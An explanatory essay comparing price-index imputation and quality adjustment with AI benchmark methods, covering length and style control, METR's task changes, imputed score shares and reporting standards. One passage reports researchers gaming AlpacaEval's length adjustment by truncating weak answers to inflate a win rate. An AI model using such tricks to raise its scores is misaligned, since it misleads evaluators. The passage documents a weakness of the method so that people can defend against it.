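If the BLS had treated every replacement as comparable, the measured rise would have been 3.92%. Quality adjustment therefore removed 1.76 percentage points, leaving a rise of 2.16%.

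That figure depends heavily on a few extreme cases. When a shop has nothing similar to a missing product, the price collector may substitute something quite different, such as a violin lesson for a piano lesson, and the price difference can then count as a difference in quality. Excluding replacements whose implied quality more than doubled or halved reduces the effect from 1.76 points to 0.54. On a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving cancel out, the effect is between 0.28% and 0.44%.

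A large adjustment can still be too small or too large. A government commission had just estimated that the CPI overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year, including 0.6 points from new products and unmeasured improvements in quality. Moulton and Moses, who worked at the BLS, replied that the agency might also adjust too much. The link method treats a price rise as a quality improvement if it coincides with a new model. In their data, replacements raised measured prices by an average of 0.34% under the link method and 5.17% under the class-mean method. The agency used these methods for different products, so the gap is consistent with their argument but does not measure the bias.

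### Length and style in AI rankings

Evaluators use much the same regression to remove the effect of an answer's length or formatting from a ranking. A grader's or voter's preference replaces the price, and length replaces memory.

In AlpacaEval, a model grader compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues created a length-controlled version because graders tend to prefer long answers. It predicts the grader's preference for each pair of answers:

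probability that the model wins = logistic(*M* + *φ* × tanh(*d*/*s*) + *I*)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. *M* is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline, and *I* allows for some instructions suiting one of them better. The length difference is *d*, its standard deviation is *s*, and *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function limits the effect of very large length differences.

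Dubois and colleagues then set *d* to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, but its longer answers add 0.4 inside the brackets for every instruction. Its raw win rate is 60%, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

The adjustment moved many models on the leaderboard of March 2024:

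| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0613) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | Up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | None |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |

It also made the score much harder to raise by writing longer answers. The score gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers shrank from 41 points to 10.

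The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on user votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker support than it seems, because people also tend to prefer longer answers and Arena's ranking did not yet adjust for length.

The adjusted win rate is an imputed value. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a model's answers are always much shorter than the baseline's, its win rate at equal length has to be extrapolated.

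Developers could exploit the adjustment too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributed their poor results to length. The adjustment then raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty that keeps *φ* small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied the same idea to human votes. Arena's ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. They added style features to it:

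probability that A beats B = logistic(*β*_A − *β*_B + Σ *γ*ₖ*z*ₖ)

The *β* values are the models' strengths, each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each *γ* measures how much that difference sways voters. The style features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, *z* is the difference divided by the combined length of both answers, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. The published ranking uses only the *β* values, which show how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

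GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, but its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to ordinary ratings by default in August 2025, because style affects votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for votes collected during ordinary chats. One removes an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other removes an advantage for models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that also has a form of style control.

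### Whether length is part of quality

Price statisticians subtract the value of extra memory because it benefits buyers. Evaluators, by contrast, subtract the effect of length because they assume that a longer answer is not a better one. They can safely assume that an answer's position on the screen has no bearing on its quality, but the same assumption is doubtful for length.

Longer answers can contain more correct information, and headings can make them easier to use. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that step-by-step reasoning may both improve an answer and lengthen it. Their regression cannot separate the two effects, so it may penalise a model for explaining its work. Some users also want a certain style for its own sake. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found from Arena votes that people's tastes differ mainly over readability, verbosity, tone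 and formatting. A ranking that holds style constant therefore leaves out much of what those users base their choices on.

Defenders of length control can reply that developers can easily change a model's style. A one-line instruction to give more detail added 14 points to GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model graders' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which is hard to explain if graders rewarded length only where it made answers better.

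The reply is convincing for claims about capability, where a score should not depend on a request for more words, but much less convincing for claims about which assistant people will like. Publishing both rankings would let readers choose, and the difference between them shows how much the adjustment matters. Evaluators could narrow the disagreement further by asking each model for short and long answers to the same random selection of questions. They could then measure the effect of length directly instead of inferring it from models that differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues plan randomised trials of this kind.

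### METR's change of tasks

A benchmark can change in the same way as a basket of goods. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also revised the instructions, the human time or both for 53 others. METR then tested 14 of its 33 models again:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
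|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR changed its task suite, its time-horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

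The new doubling time lies just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the old tasks are still in the suite. A shift this large is therefore more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new.

Price statisticians handle such changes with overlap linking. When the BLS replaces the whole sample for a category, it collects prices from both samples in one month. Suppose bread prices rise by 5% in the old sample up to that month and by 2% in the new sample afterwards. The index rises by a factor of 1.05 × 1.02 = 1.071, or 7.1%. The new sample may contain more expensive bread, but that difference does not affect the index.

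METR's repeated tests also provide an overlap, with the same models run on both suites instead of two samples taken in the same month. But no single linking factor fits the results. GPT-5's results give a factor of 1.55, which would raise GPT-4 (1106)'s horizon from 8.5 minutes to about 13, but its measured horizon on the new suite is 3.6 minutes. The ratio between strong and weak models' horizons is larger on the new tasks, and multiplying every horizon by the same number cannot change that ratio.

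From GPT-4 (1106) to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old suite and 59-fold on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's horizon on the old suite with GPT-5's on the new one gives 25-fold growth, which was not measured on either suite.

METR had to mix suites for its long-term trend because it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It combined their old horizons with new ones for later models, and the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. This is weak evidence that the change of suite did not affect the long-term trend. The trend would be steeper if METR had retested the three early models and their horizons had fallen as much as those of the GPT-4 versions did.

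METR also switched its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two changes, it ran some models on both suites with both programs. These are the horizons for o3, in minutes:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The size of each effect depends on which change comes first. If the software changes first, it lowers the horizon by 17% and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. If the tasks change first, they raise it by 23% and the software adds another 3%. The laptop's price rise was similarly either 1.9% or 2.8%, depending on which year's equation is used to value the memory. Some of the difference for o3 is probably noise, since all four horizons have wide intervals. METR concludes from all its comparisons that the software explains a relatively small part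 of the changes.

### The quality-adjusted price of AI

AI services are now themselves a subject for hedonic price indices. Developers charge for them by the token, and new models often cost about as much as the weaker ones they replace. An index that tracks each existing model's price will therefore miss most of the fall in the price of a given level of capability.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu regresses the logarithm of a model's price on its capability and a dummy variable for each month. Prices for the same models fell by 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's main hedonic index falls by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average listed price rose slightly, so the index's whole decline comes from better models.

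The amount of memory in a laptop regression is observed, whereas Zhu imputes capability by estimating it with a statistical model similar to item response theory. The benchmark scores used in that estimate may already reflect model graders' verdicts and wrong answer keys. Developers reported 26% of the scores themselves, and another 17% have no stated source.

The estimated price fall depends strongly on how Zhu handles errors in capability. It also depends on ten anchor benchmarks, which link older and newer models on one scale. Six of them worked differently for models from different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. The table gives the annual price fall with and without those six.

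| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main index) | 40% | 29% |
| Regression calibration | 53% | 30% |
| Errors ignored | 59% | 32% |

Plausible values are random draws from the range of capabilities that fit a model's scores. Zhu generates them without using prices, which weakens the estimated link between capability and price and makes the fall in prices look smaller. Regression calibration instead moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market at the same time. Zhu does not claim to know which method is right.

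A capability index can be good enough for ranking models and still be a poor basis for adjusting prices, because a price index also depends on the distances between their scores. Removing the six anchors hardly changes the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But when Zhu ignores the errors, removing the anchors halves the estimated price of each unit of capability while leaving the average gain in capability almost the same, so the quality adjustment also falls by about half.

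The data also contain a linking problem. Zhu took the prices up to July 2026 from archived web pages and the August prices from live ones. Almost all the listings changed between the two months, although the median price change for models present in both was zero. The first version of the paper included August and reported a fall of 0.73 a year in logarithms, or 52%. Ending the series in July reduced the estimated fall to 0.51, or 40%.

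The price of a completed task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, which varies widely between models. Zhu tried to calculate a price per task, but the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026. Applying those counts to earlier months is carry-forward imputation in reverse, and it hides any change in how many tokens a model used. The resulting estimates are too uncertain to show whether the price per task rose or fell.

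According to Zhu, the BLS currently tracks the prices of the same software products without hedonic adjustment, and two economists have proposed experimental software indices that use benchmark scores. If an official index used them, errors in graders, answer keys or published scores could affect measured inflation.

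## Calculating the imputed share of a score

An imputed share needs a denominator. Some readers misunderstood the CPI's table of imputation sources because its percentages are shares of the imputed prices, not of all prices. For an AI score, the denominator can be the number of items, their total weight, the change between two models or the variance of the result, and the imputed share can differ greatly depending on which is used.

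### An invented scorecard

The results below are invented for illustration. A test has 100 pass-or-fail tasks. A program checks 60 of them and a model grader judges 30. The other ten are too expensive to run, so an expert estimates whether each model would pass.

| Source of the result | Tasks | Old model passes | New model passes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 60 | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Model grader | 30 | 18 | 27 | 9 |
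| Expert's estimate | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 64 | 77 | 13 |

The **share of items** is the number of imputed items divided by the number of all items, which here is 40/100, or 40%. It is the easiest share to calculate, and it gives the fraction of results someone would have to check to make the whole score observed. The imputed share of the new model's passes would be 35/77, or 45%, but that leaves out imputed failures, which affect the score just as much.

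The **share of weight** is the weight of imputed items divided by the weight of all items. It is also 40% if every task counts equally. If the ten estimated tasks each count three times as much as any other task because they are the hardest, the imputed weight is 60 out of a total of 120, so the share is 50%.

The **share of change** is the change from imputed items divided by the total change. With equal weights, this is 11/13, or 85%. The new model passed two more of the program-checked tasks than the old one, a difference that could easily be luck.

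The share of change can exceed 100%. If the new model had passed only 36 of the program-checked tasks, the total gain would be 7 points, with 11 from imputed results and −4 from observed ones, and the share would be 157%. The percentage can be very large when the total change is close to zero, so giving the points themselves, such as "11 of the 13 points", is clearer.

### Share of variance

Multiple imputation is a method that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for surveys with missing answers. It fills each gap several times with random draws instead of once with a best guess. For the scorecard, one round could work like this:

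1. Draw error rates for the grader from the range that fits its calibration sample.
2. Use those rates to draw a pass or a fail for each of the 30 graded tasks. Most tasks that the grader passed will come out as passes, but not all.
3. Draw a result for each of the ten estimated tasks, based on how often the expert was right about tasks that someone later ran.
4. Add the 60 observed results, which stay the same, and calculate the score.

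Suppose five rounds give the new model 74%, 80%, 77%, 75% and 79%. The formulas for combining them, known as Rubin's rules, appear in *Why and when multiple imputation works*. Here *m* is the number of rounds, and the variances are in squared percentage points:

- The combined score is the average, 77%.
- The within-imputation variance *U* is the usual sampling variance, averaged over the rounds. It comes from having only 100 tasks and is 17.7.
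- The between-imputation variance *B* is the variance of the five scores, 6.5.
- The total variance is *T* = *U* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B* = 17.7 + 1.2 × 6.5 = 25.5.

The **share of variance** due to imputation is (1 + 1/*m*) × *B* / *T* = 7.8/25.5 = 31%. The standard error is 5.0 points, compared with 4.2 if the evaluator treats the imputed results as observed.

Rubin's fraction of missing information is a closely related measure that also adjusts for the limited number of rounds:

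fraction of missing information = (*r* + 2/(*ν* + 3)) / (1 + *r*)

Here *r* = (1 + 1/*m*) × *B* / *U*, and *ν* = (*m* − 1)(1 + 1/*r*)². For the scorecard, *r* is 0.44, *ν* is about 43 and the fraction is 34%. Under a common guideline, a fraction of up to 20% is modest, 30% is moderately large and 50% is high.

Five rounds are too few for a reliable figure. Pan and Wei (2018), in *Improved methods for estimating fraction of missing information in multiple imputation*, show that with five rounds the usual formula can overstate the fraction by about 25%. They suggest either using at least 100 rounds or calculating *B*/(*U* + *B*) instead. The second formula gives 27% for the scorecard.

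The share of variance can be very different from the share of items. Madley-Dowd, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *The proportion of missing data should not be used to guide decisions*, simulated studies with different amounts of missing data and different amounts of other information about the missing values:

| Missing outcomes | Other information | Fraction of missing information | Standard error |
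|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Little | 0.38 | 0.032 |
| 60% | More | 0.37 | 0.031 |
| 80% | Most | 0.35 | 0.030 |

The estimates were about equally precise, although the last dataset had twice as many gaps as the first. Similarly, a test with 80 tasks and an accurate grader can give a more certain score than one with 40 tasks and a poor grader.

The share of variance covers only the errors that the random draws allow for. If an evaluator runs the same grader five times and treats the results as five imputations, the variance between them measures the grader's consistency, not its accuracy. A grader that passes the same wrong answers every time has a between-imputation variance of zero. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in surveys. When language models fill in missing answers, the draws do not include uncertainty about the imputation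 model itself, so the combined variance can be too small.

The economist Charles Manski criticises the method more broadly in *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022). He argues that repeating the draws only gives a better approximation of the assumed distribution of the missing values, and that this distribution may be wrong. Rubin accepted that the people who create the data must model the missing values correctly, but Manski sees little evidence that they can. For AI scores, the criticism applies most to the expert's estimates, because nobody has run those tasks. It applies less to graded answers, since people can check some of them.

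### Worst-case bounds

Manski recommends calculating what the data show without any assumption about the missing values. For a pass-or-fail test, this means counting every imputed result as a fail and then every one as a pass:

- lower bound = weight of observed passes / weight of all items
- upper bound = lower bound + imputed share of weight

The new model's score is therefore between 42% and 82%, and the old model's is between 40% and 80%. The gap between the bounds always equals the imputed share of weight, which is 40 points here.

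The imputation method can make a large difference within such a range. In Manski's example, 38.4% of US families had missing income data in 2011. The Census Bureau filled the gaps with answers from similar people and arrived at a family poverty rate of 17.6%. Without any assumption about the missing data, the rate could have been anywhere from 13.9% to 33.9%. This range is 20 points wide rather than 38.4, probably because some families with missing data had reported enough income to rule out poverty.

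The bounds are even wider for a comparison. If the new model failed every imputed task and the old one passed them all, the new model would be 38 points worse. In the opposite case, it would be 42 points better. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called best-worst and worst-best case analysis, when patients drop out of a trial, according to *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data*.

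Many researchers find such ranges too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case method for surveys in 1954, later came to share this view. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that stronger assumptions make a result more precise but less credible, and that people who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the bounds. A range from −38 to +42 points is useless for deciding which model is better, but it does show that the 13-point gain depends on trusting the grader and the expert.

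### Narrowing the range

More model verdicts cannot narrow the range by themselves, because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that without outside evidence about the graders' accuracy, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however many models give a verdict.

A calibration sample provides that evidence. If the grader's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*, and it passes a share *w* of the answers, Chen and colleagues show that the true rate lies between these limits:

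(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ true rate ≤ *w*/*a*

Limits are capped at 0% and 100%. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8 in the calibration sample. The grader passed 90% of the new model's 30 answers, so between 87.5% and 100% of the 30 are correct, or about 26 to 30 answers. For the old model, the limits are 50% and 66.7%, or 15 to 20 answers. The table ignores sampling error, as if the test were much larger with the same proportions.

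| What the evaluator accepts | New model | Old model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the observed results | 42–82% | 40–80% | −38 to +42 |
| Also the grader's minimum accuracy | 68–82% | 55–70% | −2 to +27 |
| Also the expert's estimates | 76–80% | 61–66% | +10 to +19 |
| All results as reported | 77% | 64% | +13 |

We can also settle the comparison without the expert by assuming that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. Its errors then shrink the gap between them, so the true gain on the graded tasks is at least the reported 9 points. This makes the new model at least 1 point better overall, even if it fails all ten estimated tasks and the old model passes them all. The assumption may be wrong, since graders can score some models higher for their style.

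A calibration sample narrows the range only for the kinds of task it contains. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three graders that judged AI agents on web tasks. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Error rates from short runs would therefore give a badly wrong correction for long ones.

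Ameur and colleagues suggest correcting the score for tasks the calibration sample covers and leaving the rest as a range. In their constructed example, the covered tasks contribute 44.5 points and the other 20% of tasks could contribute from 0 to 20. This gives a range of 44.5% to 64.5%, which includes the true rate of 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to all the tasks gives 43.1%, which is below the range.

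Covering every kind of task takes many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 kinds by length, subject and use of tools, 600 labels covered only 21% of the runs well enough, and 4,800 covered 80%. Having people check a random 12% of the runs worked much better, with an average error of about 2 points. This works because random selection ensures that the unchecked results are missing at random.

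### The score on observed tasks alone

An evaluator could avoid imputation by reporting only the score on the 60 program-checked tasks. The new model would score 42 out of 60, or 70%, and the old one 67%. But applying the 70% to the whole test assumes that the new model would also pass 28 of the other 40 tasks (70%). Similarly, dropping missing bread prices from a price index assumes that they rose as much as the prices that remain in it.

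This assumption is often doubtful, because programs can check some kinds of work and not others. Suppose the 60 tasks are coding problems and the other 40 are advice to people in distress. The coding results can't show whether the imputed results for the advice are right. If people later judge those 40 tasks and confirm all the imputed results, the gain was 13 points, and the observed-only comparison missed most of it. If they find instead that the grader favored the new model's tone, the gain of 3 points may be closer to the truth.

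The observed-only score is still a useful measure of coding, as long as nobody presents it as a measure of the whole test. Having people judge ten randomly chosen advice replies would provide more information about the advice than leaving all the replies out.

### Chains of imputed values

An item can have more than one imputed input. For example, a grader may judge a task whose difficulty was an expert's guess. The guess doesn't affect a plain pass rate, but it matters if harder tasks count for more or if the evaluator fits a time horizon to the results.

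Suppose an expert estimated the human working time for 12 of the 60 program-checked tasks, 8 of the 30 graded ones and all ten estimated ones. The scorecard then has 40 imputed results and 30 imputed lengths:

| | Timed length | Estimated length |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result | 48 | 12 |
| Imputed result | 22 | 18 |

Adding 40% and 30% gives 70%, but this counts 18 tasks twice. The share with at least one imputed input is 52%. Without knowing the overlap, a reader could conclude only that this share was between 40% and 70%.

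The effects of separate changes on a score cannot simply be added. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's noise correction lowered the 50% time horizon by 36%, and leaving out public tasks lowered it by 40%. Making both changes lowered it by about 55%, rather than the sum of 76%, to 5 hours 20 minutes.

Shares of variance add up only if the errors are independent. Suppose errors in the verdicts have a standard deviation of 3 points and errors in the lengths have a standard deviation of 4. If they are independent, the total variance is 9 + 16 = 25 and the standard deviation is 5 points. If they always move together, the standard deviation is 3 + 4 = 7 points and the variance is 49. The additional 24 can't be attributed to either source alone. Errors could move together if the same model estimates the difficulty of a task and grades the answer, and misunderstands the task both times.

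Errors can also carry over from one imputation to the next. *Inference with Imputed Data* discusses surveys that follow the same people for years, where filling in one year's answers from the previous year's imputed ones carries forward any earlier mistake. *Model form and predictors* notes that the variables used to fill gaps usually have gaps themselves, which can lead to a series of further imputations. An evaluator can account for this by redrawing all the uncertain inputs in every round of multiple imputation, preserving any links between their errors, and recalculating the whole score.

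For a simple count, each item can go into a single category according to its least directly observed input:

- **Observed:** every input comes from a direct check.
- **Imputed:** at least one input is imputed, but none is extrapolated.
- **Extrapolated:** at least one input is an estimate for conditions outside the tested range.

If the ten tasks that nobody ran are also longer than any task the evaluator has tested, the scorecard has 48 observed, 42 imputed and 10 extrapolated items. These categories do not overlap, so their shares add up to 100%.

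Under this rule, one unimportant guess can make an otherwise well-checked item count as imputed. The rule should therefore cover only inputs that can change the item's contribution to the score. For a plain pass rate, the 12 program-checked tasks with estimated lengths would still count as observed.

### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Most useful measure | Scorecard result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two models | Share of change, with bounds on the difference | 11 of 13 points |
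| Tracking a trend | Share of weight at each date, and share of change | 40% at both dates |
| Checking a safety threshold | Bounds on the score | 42–82% |
| Judging the precision of one score | Share of variance | 31% |

For a trend, a stable imputed share matters more than a low one. Suppose a lenient grader adds 10 percentage points to the pass rate on the tasks it judges. If it judges 30% of the test every year, it adds 3 points to every score, and the trend is unaffected. If the evaluator later has it judge 60%, it adds 6 points, and the trend includes a false 3-point gain. A stable share is not enough if the grader changes or becomes more lenient with newer models.

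The bound to compare with a safety threshold depends on which error would be dangerous. If the scorecard measures a dangerous capability, the relevant bound is the upper one, 82%, which is the new model's score if it passes every imputed task. If extra safeguards are required at 85%, the model is below the threshold even in that case. If they are required at 80%, the reported score of 77% is not enough to rule out the need for them.

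If the scorecard instead measures safe behaviour and a model must score at least 65% before release, the lower bound matters. Based on the observed results alone, the lower bound is 42%, so the developer could not release the new model. The calibration sample raises it to 68%, so the model would meet the threshold even if it failed all ten estimated tasks. However, a score based on only 100 tasks is subject to sampling error, and the model's true rate on similar tasks could still be below 65%.

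## Reporting and auditing imputed components

Readers need to see the imputed share next to the score. European price statisticians had to quickly work out how to do this in spring 2020, when lockdowns closed shops and kept price collectors at home.

### Eurostat's flags

The European Central Bank bases its inflation target on the harmonised index of consumer prices, which national statistical offices compile under common rules from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. *Measuring inflation in the EU in times of COVID-19* (Lamboray, Evangelista and Konijn) describes how the offices handled missing prices. They first looked for the prices elsewhere, for instance on a shop's website or by telephone, and did not count a price from a reliable second source as imputed. They then imputed the rest and flagged a category with a "U", meaning low reliability, if imputed prices made up more than half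 of its weight or of its number of prices. Eurostat published the flags and the methods and imputed shares that each country reported.

Imputed prices made up more than 30% of the euro area index in April 2020 and 3% by July. These are shares of the whole index, unlike the percentages in the BLS table. Some offices also published their own details. For April, the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia listed each spending group's imputed share, from 0.1% for food to 44% for restaurants and hotels, and a code for the method used.

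The flag is crude, because a category with 51% imputed prices looks the same as one with 100%, and a category with 49% has no flag. *Consumption patterns and inflation measurement issues during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kouvavas, Trezzi and colleagues, 2020), written for the European Central Bank, charts imputation from the flags and gives about 1% for July instead of 3%. The difference probably comes from imputed prices in categories below the 50% line.

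Users still made use of the information. Kouvavas and colleagues showed that recreation was the worst affected category, and explained that a new data source does not necessarily make an index unreliable. For example, supermarket checkout data reflected what people bought quite closely when price collectors could not visit food markets. BNP Paribas (2021) wrote in February that inflation data had become noisy, partly because 18% of services had imputed prices in January. The bank thought this might explain why bond yields hardly moved after a surprising inflation figure.

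Lamboray and colleagues used the flags to recalculate the index in two ways. Leaving out the flagged categories gave lower annual inflation than the published index, and carrying their old values forward gave even lower inflation. Nobody outside the national offices could have done this without knowing which categories to change.

Eurostat introduced this system for an emergency. In *Covid-19 and the Harmonized Index of Consumer Prices*, Konijn (2021) planned to continue it only as long as necessary. ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, treats the imputation rate as a general quality indicator for consumer price indices. It defines the rate as the proportion of prices that a country has to estimate.

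### A second index beside the main one

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve uses for its 2% inflation target. The same news releases include a "market-based" version, which relies mainly on observed transactions and leaves out most imputed spending, such as the value of financial services that customers receive without paying for them.

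The name "market-based" can mislead, though. The index also leaves out things that people pay for, including most insurance and gambling. It keeps the imputed rent of homeowners, one of the largest items in the basket, because BEA wants the index to be comparable with the CPI.

Economists compare the two indices to see how much the excluded items matter. O'Trakoun and Stack (2026), in *A Tale of Two PCEs*, report that annual inflation in November 2025 was 2.8% on the full index and 2.5% on the market-based one. The largest gap was in financial services and insurance, where prices rose by 6.12% on the full index and 0.82% on the market-based one. They cite research that found that market-based inflation predicts near-term PCE inflation better than the full index does, and suggest that inflation may have been closer to the target than the full index indicated. But market-based inflation then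 rose, from 2.6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Market-based PCE (chain-type price index)* (2026).

### What AI reporting rules ask for

Rules for reporting AI evaluations tend to ask how an evaluator graded the answers, rather than how much of the score depends on that grading. The most detailed is STREAM, a voluntary standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria, several of which concern imputed components:

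| Component | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it, who checked it, and what happened to ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Their number and qualifications, whether they graded blind, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements |
| Model grader | Which model it was, how the developer modified and instructed it, and how well it agreed with people or another grader |

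Measuring agreement with another model grader only compares one imputed verdict with another. Under STREAM, a developer that never validated its grader can also get full credit by briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly flawed evaluation can meet every criterion.

None of the 28 criteria explicitly requires reports to give the imputed share of a score. The closest requirement, in a footnote, is that if a test mixes answer formats, such as multiple choice and free text, "reports must list each type and indicate the proportion". When a program scores the multiple-choice answers and a model grades the free-text ones, the free-text proportion is the imputed share of the verdicts. This proportion doesn't cover imputed answer keys.

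Government guidance is more general. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduced a draft of voluntary practices. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network tells evaluators to validate model graders against human judgements on a representative sample, keep the graders' logs, and use the same graders and rubrics for all the models they compare. It also mentions prediction-powered inference as a way to make the results more reliable.

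According to the network, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test. A developer could hardly demonstrate this without evidence of how often its grader is wrong.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks a related question about automated measures: "to what degree did humans audit these measures for accuracy?" An evaluator who answers that people checked 200 of 2,000 model verdicts also discloses that the other 90% are unchecked.

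Developers' reports fall short of these standards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, but the best-documented single evaluation met only 11 of the 20 that applied to it. The reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed.

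Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results from many sources. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported comparable results, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

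### METR's labels for human times

One AI disclosure already resembles Eurostat's flags. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the organisation calculated time horizons on several existing benchmarks and marked each one in a table according to its human times:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green tick | People attempted every task |
| Yellow square | Approximate annotations, or human data for a random sample of tasks |
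| Red cross | Estimated times only |

Readers can easily see which horizons are based on weak data, and an appendix explains where the task times came from. For SWE-bench Verified, METR used OpenAI's annotations of how long an engineer would need. For a mock mathematics competition, it assumed that test takers would divide 180 minutes among 15 questions, with the longest question taking five times as long as the shortest.

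The marks would be more useful if they separated observed times from imputed ones. The yellow square covers both annotators' guesses and real timings of a random sample, though the timings are much better evidence. Even the green tick does not guarantee observed lengths, because people can attempt a task without finishing it. In METR's own suite at the time, around 24 of 170 tasks had estimated lengths because nobody had completed them successfully.

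### Five practices for evaluators

Before testing begins, evaluators should write down how they will handle missing values. *Verbraucherpreise* (2022), from the German state statistical office Statistik Hessen, presents such a rule as a one-page decision tree. The first step is to check whether the missing price is available from another source of the same quality. If it is not, the tree leads to a method such as using a seasonal pattern, the price change of a broader category or last month's price. An AI evaluator's version would cover crashed runs, refusals, timeouts and answers the grader could not parse. The BLS had such a rule in October 2025, and its experience suggests that evaluators should test the last-resort method before they need it.

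Every item needs a flag showing where its verdict came from, with separate flags for its answer key and its human time if the score uses them. Each flag can be a single letter. If the item-level results are public, others can recalculate the score without the imputed items, as Lamboray and colleagues did with the price index.

A companion score based on the observed items is the counterpart of the market-based PCE index. It usually covers a narrower range of work than the main score, so the evaluator should state exactly which items it includes.

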